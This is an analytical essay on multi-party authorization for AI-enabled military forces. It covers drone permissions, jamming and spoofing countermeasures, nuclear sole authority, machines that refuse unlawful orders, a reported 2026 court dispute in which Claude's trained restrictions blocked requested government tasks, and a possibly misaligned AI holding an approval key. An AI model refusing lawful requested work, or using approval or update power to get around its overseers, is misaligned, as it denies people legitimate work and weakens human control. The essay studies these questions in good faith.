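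An area lock keeps the drones inside a boundary that the keyholders have signed. This limit is easy to check as long as the drone's position reading is correct. An enemy who imitates satellite navigation signals could make a drone outside the boundary register as inside it, so the drone needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map.

Software updates need the strictest authorization requirements, because a malicious update could remove all the other safeguards. Updates are rarely urgent by military standards, so requiring many approvals does little harm. The keyholders should sign the exact version, and at least one of them should have test results that did not come from the supplier. Changes to the list of keyholders need equal protection, because a plotter could otherwise replace keyholders who would refuse.

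The number of approvals required can rise with the size of the force. A commander might control up to 50 drones alone, need approval from two of three keyholders for up to 500, and need three of five beyond that. A drone can't tell how many others the commander has already sent, so the system has to enforce these limits when it grants control. Each drone obeys only a commander whose signed certificate lists that drone's serial number, and a commander can't get a certificate for a 51st drone without the other keyholders. The keyholders' devices need a shared record of active certificates so that a commander can't avoid the limits by splitting a large request into small ones.

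A complete scheme might look like this, though the right numbers would differ from one force to another.

| Decision | Consent required | Permission lasts | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Commander alone | 24 hours | Continue, then return |
| Attack with up to 50 drones | Commander alone | 6 hours | Hold fire and keep watching |
| Attack with 51 to 500 drones | 2 of 3 | 6 hours | Hold fire and keep watching |
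| Attack with more than 500 drones | 3 of 5 | 2 hours | Hold fire and turn back |
| Defense against incoming missiles | 2 of 3, in advance | 24 hours | Keep firing within the limits |
| Software update or new keyholder | 4 of 7 | One use | Make no change |

### Expiry, lost links and self-defense

Permissions should expire because a recall order may not get through. But frequent renewal creates more opportunities for failure. A six-hour permission needs 120 renewals in 30 days. With one attempt at each renewal, a scheme that requires three of five keyholders would fail about once, and one that requires both of two keyholders would fail about 23 times. Keyholders can avoid most of these lapses by starting each renewal an hour early, which leaves time to try again.

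Renewal can also become a formality. By the hundredth renewal, the keyholders may be approving a mission that none of them has thought about for a week. Each renewal request should show what has changed since the last one, such as civilians returning to the area.

In another Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when its link drops or its sensors become unreliable, and regain them slowly after it recovers. Otherwise, an enemy could jam it, stop for a moment, and feed it a false target just as it regained permission to fire. Because one clean image should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted ones, restoring a permission might require a period of good data, agreement from an independent sensor, or fresh approval from the operator.

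Meanwhile the weapon would keep doing whatever it still safely could, such as navigating, tracking a target or relaying messages. This partly answers the objection that an enemy could create a safe haven by jamming, since the drones would still be watching when the jamming stopped.

Slow recovery has a weakness that Oktenli plays down. If a weapon needs a full minute of clean signals, an enemy who jams for one second in every minute can indefinitely prevent it from firing. Short bursts also use less energy than continuous jamming and are harder to locate. Fresh approval from the keyholders could break the cycle, but only if their message gets through between the bursts. Designers therefore have to set the recovery time by testing it against an enemy who knows the rule.

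Simmons describes one way to lower the threshold when communications fail, in which two colonels or three majors could release a missile, with more officers required at the lower rank. But letting fewer people decide because the others are out of contact would give an enemy or a plotter a reason to jam communications. A unit that falls back on local keyholders should also get narrower powers, such as defending its own position but not starting a new attack.

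An AI-enabled force can't wait for a vote before defending itself, so the keyholders have to approve self-defense in advance. They also have to set tight limits on it. Otherwise, a commander could fly drones up to an enemy position, wait for someone to shoot at them, and call the resulting attack self-defense. A better rule lets the drones fire only at weapons approaching a protected place, and not pursue whoever launched those weapons.

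Stopping an attack should normally take fewer people than starting one. If any one of five keyholders could recall a mission, a single person with doubts could prevent a disaster. But if each keyholder has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them is and could halt the force at a critical moment. That risk may be acceptable for an attack that the force can launch again the next day. Switching off an air defense system could reasonably require two or three people.

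### The objection from speed

Commanders will object that multi-party authorization is too slow for war. The delay would come mainly from people reviewing the decision, since the cryptography adds a couple of seconds at most.

Kane and Chaudhry report roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of the war with Iran. Giving each target two 20-minute reviews would take about 667 hours of work, which would require 28 posts staffed round the clock. With three eight-hour shifts per post, 84 officers would work each day, and covering leave and days off would bring the roster to about 140. Each officer would review 24 targets per shift. At 5,000 targets a day, the force would need 139 posts.

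Twenty-eight posts would be too few. They would be busy 99% of the time, so any rush of targets would create a backlog that took days to clear. With 35 posts, the reviewers would have about a fifth of their time free to absorb a rush. An enemy could also try to overload the reviewers with decoys. Five hundred convincing decoys would occupy 14 posts for a full day, though without the reviews the force would have wasted its missiles on them.

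The reviewers could work far from the front, even in another country, as long as their communication links held. More staff would not remove the delay from each review. Authorization takes at least 20 minutes if two people review a target at the same time, and at least 40 if one waits for the other. Simultaneous review also keeps the second person from copying the first. Drones can follow a mobile target during the review, but that ties them up and works only where they can survive.

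Keyholders could instead approve whole missions. If the 1,000 targets fell into 50 missions and two people each spent two hours on every mission, nine posts would be enough. Each person would then have only six minutes per target, less than a third of the time. The saving makes sense for 20 similar radars in open desert, but not for 20 buildings in a city.

### Which decisions does it suit?

Multi-party authorization works best for decisions that are rare, large and possible to prepare in advance, such as committing thousands of drones, opening a campaign, extending an attack to a new area or kind of target, or releasing weapons from storage. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with about 100 small drones smuggled close to their targets in wooden containers. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) reports that each drone had its own pilot. An autonomous version would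 need far fewer people and would therefore lose the informal check that many pilots provide. Requiring approval from three of five keyholders would cause almost no delay, because the planners would have plenty of time to get it before the launch.

Strikes on fixed targets in populated areas also suit the scheme, because a building will still be there in an hour. The second keyholder is useful here mainly because they have time and separate evidence, and approval from two of three keyholders is probably enough.

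Multi-party authorization works poorly against fleeting targets. A military will lose many of them if it requires two full reviews, and cutting the reviews to a few seconds still adds delay while providing little of the benefit of a second reviewer. For these targets, it is better to let one trained officer decide, with narrow limits on the area, the weapon and the number of strikes.

Help for troops under fire should work like missile defense, where the other keyholders approve the rules beforehand and the officer on the spot applies them. Under this system, the UN and NATO would have agreed in advance that an attack on the observation posts around Srebrenica entitled the Dutch commander to air support, and on July 6 the commander would have needed to ask only the pilots.

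## Who checks the person at the top when machines carry out the orders?

A two-person rule can restrain a commander only if somebody has the power to impose it on that commander. Nobody has imposed one on the US president. The president alone decides whether to launch, and the codes, keys and votes of a Minuteman launch all serve to carry out that decision.

Knight-Boyle traces this sole authority largely to policy and custom, supported by the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. In 1962 President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to make the decision, and that "History had given him this power." In a poll Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the arrangement.

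The remaining check on a reckless president is that subordinates may question or refuse an order. An AI-enabled force could have few such subordinates, so it matters how well human refusal has worked.

### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. When he got no answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership".

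At the board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

Accounts differ on whether Hering would have obeyed a real launch order. General Russell Dougherty said Hering had attached conditions to his promise to turn the key. Hering said he had always been willing to obey, but wanted to know what checks the president faced. If Dougherty was right, the Air Force removed a man who might have refused a valid order, and a force built for prompt retaliation probably has to do that. By Hering's account, though, the Air Force removed him because he asked about the checks on the president.

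An officer who refuses also takes a large personal risk, because disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Since launch crews know so little about an order, the refusal would have to come from the officers at the command center or the head of US Strategic Command. Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle he couldn't imagine those officers carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible.

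Greg Weaver, another former official, worries less about a president who goes mad when there is no crisis than about one who is erratic during a war, when far more strikes can be lawful. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. An AI decision-support system could produce the forecast needed to justify such a strike, and the officers who had to judge the order might have no other forecast to rely on.

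### Two officials who tried to step in

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle cites only Schlesinger's obituary in The New York Times, published 40 years later, and no written order.

The second episode is better documented because General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified about it to Congress in September 2021. In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. Especially concerned after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, he also advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president ordered a launch. He told Congress that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command.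 On that account, he was making sure he would be consulted, not claiming a veto.

Neither president ordered a launch, so nobody knows whether either arrangement would have worked. Officers had no duty to obey Schlesinger or Milley over the president, and either man might have been unable to stop a launch order he heard about. An official could also quietly step into the chain of command for bad reasons.

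Both arrangements also needed officers who would make a phone call. A machine that accepts any correctly signed order will not make that call unless someone has built in that step.

### A second consent for the president

In 2017 the national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a law requiring the secretary of defense to certify that a nuclear order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Either official could name someone to act for them. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack.

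The main advantage is that officers would no longer have to disobey anyone. A command center that received an order without the certificates could treat it as incomplete, much as a missile crew treats a message with the wrong codes. Betts and Waxman thought safeguards that depended on military disobedience without clear legal backing were unreliable and set a bad constitutional precedent.

Members of Congress have proposed other versions. Representative Scott Peters's 2025 bill would make the secretary of defense certify to Congress that a first strike was valid and legal. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a first strike, because they consider such a strike an obvious act of war.

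The first objection is that the rule would slow a strike. The exemption for enemy attacks answers most of this objection, since a president who wants to strike first can usually wait an hour. But Knight-Boyle points out that officials would have to agree on whether the exemption applied, and arguing over it could cause delay or confuse the chain of command. For example, they could disagree about whether an attack has begun if a warning system indicates that an enemy is fueling its missiles.

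The exemption also means that a president who wrongly believes missiles are on the way would need no certificate, so the proposal guards against a rash first strike but not against mistaken retaliation. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina would address false alarms by taking land-based missiles off high alert, which would give the president more time. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when technicians switch them back on, and that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert.

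The second objection is that requiring a second official's consent could weaken deterrence. If an enemy killed that official, or if the official and the president disagreed, the United States might be unable to respond. This is a strong argument against a veto over retaliation but a weaker one against a rule limited to first strikes, although an ally that relies on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first might disagree.

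The third objection is constitutional. Knight-Boyle doubts that a court would let an unelected official veto the commander in chief's use of force. The attorney general's certificate is easier to defend, since the president has no right to order an unlawful strike, but an attorney general who can withhold it has a veto in practice. Congressional approval avoids the problem of unelected officials, but it could restrict the president's command of a war already under way, and presidents have often used force without asking Congress.

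The certifying officials also owe their jobs to the president. In October 1973, Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. A president could look for a compliant secretary of defense in the same way, but the search would take time and attract attention, which might be enough to stop an impulsive order.

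Congress would also have to decide how much one certificate covered. A president may release codes for backup strikes along with those for the first strike, and Blair and colleagues add that a submarine can pause after one missile and resume later without new authentication from the president. A certificate for the first strike should therefore not cover later ones.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and treats this as a reason to eliminate them. Knight-Boyle also expects no president to accept limits on that authority voluntarily. Limits may be slightly easier to establish for conventional AI-enabled forces, because no president has yet grown used to commanding such forces alone.

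### What machines would take away

The Air Force wanted Hering to respond to a valid order almost automatically, so replacing missile crews with software would make refusal only slightly less likely. Replacing soldiers in a conventional force would make a much bigger difference. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see whether the people are armed, and can tell without a briefing from headquarters that the order is wrong. Torges therefore considers requiring a second party's consent and having machines refuse a narrow set of orders as possible substitutes for the soldiers' ability to refuse.

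Requiring approval from a second human authority would work better with machines than with people. An officer under pressure might accept a president's order that lacked the second authority's certificate, but correctly designed drones would reject it. For operations inside the country, where a coup is the main danger, a panel chosen by the legislature could hold the second key, so that the president couldn't dismiss its members.

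This design has most of the problems of the nuclear proposals, including the constitutional one. It also removes the officer who would have the sense to act if an enemy killed the panel, so the panel would need deputies and would have to approve defense against an invasion in advance. The panel would also approve an order without seeing how the machines carried it out. If it approved an order to "protect the parliament", a plotter could use the same drones to keep the members out.

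### Machines that refuse

Soldiers have a narrow duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Engineers could try to build the same duty into a machine, which would be present where the soldier used to be and could respond to what its sensors detected.

The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a well-designed system may apply doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical constraints more consistently than a person deciding in the moment. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* raises the harder question of whether autonomous command systems could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or enemy interference. Consistency can also be harmful if the machine is wrong, because every copy may refuse the same lawful order.

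Even a fairly accurate machine would refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones, because plainly unlawful orders are rare. Suppose a force gives 10,000 orders a day, one of them plainly unlawful. If its machines refuse 90% of unlawful orders and 0.1% of lawful ones, they will refuse about ten lawful orders a day and will refuse the unlawful one on about nine days out of ten.

Commanders would soon demand a way to override the refusals. If the commander who gave the order could override a refusal, the safeguard wouldn't stop a commander who has gone bad. A legal officer outside the chain of command could hold the override instead, with a manageable load of about eleven cases a day. A refusal would then send the order to a second person for review rather than block it outright. This review is too slow for missile defense, where the rule would have to be narrower still.

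An enemy who learned the rule could make lawful orders look unlawful, for instance by painting hospital markings on an ammunition depot or moving prisoners next to a rocket launcher. Human soldiers can be fooled this way too, but a trick that fools one machine will probably fool thousands. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but then the public could not judge whether it was any good.

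A plotter would make an unlawful order look lawful. A general staging a coup, for example, might tell the drones that terrorists had occupied the parliament. Having machines refuse unlawful orders therefore works best when they can check the relevant facts, such as whether they are about to fire inside their own capital, without relying on the commander.

Somebody also has to write the rule. Military lawyers know the law best, but they work for the people the rule is meant to restrain. A legislature has more right to decide, but it works slowly and writes in general terms. A supplier's engineers can write precise rules and are independent of the commander, but they aren't accountable to voters. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers went to court over a closely related problem.

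### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company also trains restrictions into the model. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), these trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested.

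In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's reasons. Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The questions made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic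 suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one as unconstitutional retaliation, calling it an "empty invocation of national security". On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals case depended on the word "manipulate". The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority focused on what Anthropic did and required no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception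 and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. So under this ruling, a supplier's power to make a model refuse can count as a national security risk even when the supplier is open about it and means well.

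The ruling does not stop the government from asking for a model that refuses unlawful orders. An "any lawful use" contract doesn't entitle a commander to use the model unlawfully, and Anthropic's two limits covered uses that the department might consider lawful. But a supplier that added its own refusal rule against the department's wishes would seriously risk losing its contracts.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending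 when Morse wrote on November 20.

### The case against a machine veto

The government's supporters have a serious argument, because if a model stops halfway through a rescue, the people waiting for it may die. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, citing Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

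The objection is also democratic, because voters can remove a president but not a company's executives or the engineers who write its refusal rules. The company might also add more rules. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

These arguments are stronger against a supplier's veto than against one written by a legislature. Lawmakers could define a short list of forbidden acts, and the military could enforce it in separate software that the supplier can't change. Removing an item could require several approvals, like any other software update. The department could also keep using a tested version until the next one passes the same tests, though its policy of adopting new models within 30 days leaves little time for testing.

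At the hearing, Katsas also raised the concern that the model is unpredictable even without a kill switch, which a legislature can't fix. But other companies' models are unpredictable too, and in everything they do, not only in when they refuse. A commander who can't predict when a model will refuse also has reason to doubt its target lists.

The fewer people a military keeps, the more it needs a machine veto. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, an American radio station. If each drone has a human operator who can see the target and refuse to attack, a machine veto adds risk for a modest benefit. The veto is more useful when one officer directs 500 drones, because almost nobody is left to refuse.

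### An AI among the approvers

An AI could instead hold one of the keys in a multi-party scheme. It would always be available, could read the whole file in seconds and would have no family for an enemy to threaten. Its value depends on whether it would make different mistakes from the AI that recommended the strike, and the research on correlated errors gives reason to doubt that it would.

Suppose two people each approve 10% of unsound requests and refuse 10% of sound ones, independently of each other. An AI approver has the same error rates. The table compares an AI whose errors are independent with one that repeats the advising AI's mistake and approves every unsound request.

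| Consent required | Unsound requests approved, independent AI | Unsound requests approved, AI repeats the mistake | Sound requests blocked, independent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people, no AI | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 19% | 2.8% |
| Both people and the AI | 0.1% | 1% | 27% |

Letting the AI's vote replace a person's is dangerous. If the AI repeats a person's mistake, one careless person is enough to release the force, and the scheme approves nearly twice as many unsound requests as a single officer would. If both people must still consent, a bad AI approver neither weakens nor strengthens the "never" side.

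An AI approver is more likely to be useful if its job differs from the adviser's. Without access to the adviser's recommendation, it could compare the order with the mission the keyholders approved, or with a separately maintained map of schools and hospitals. Much of this needs only simple software, which is easier to test than a large model.

Whoever can update an AI keyholder controls its vote. A president who wants to get past five human keyholders has to persuade or replace at least some of them, and any of them might tell a journalist. One update could change the votes of five AI keyholders that run the same model. An AI keyholder might also be misaligned. For both reasons, its approval should never count toward the number needed to release a force. Its refusal could send the order to another person for review, so a faulty or hostile AI could at worst use its key to delay the order.
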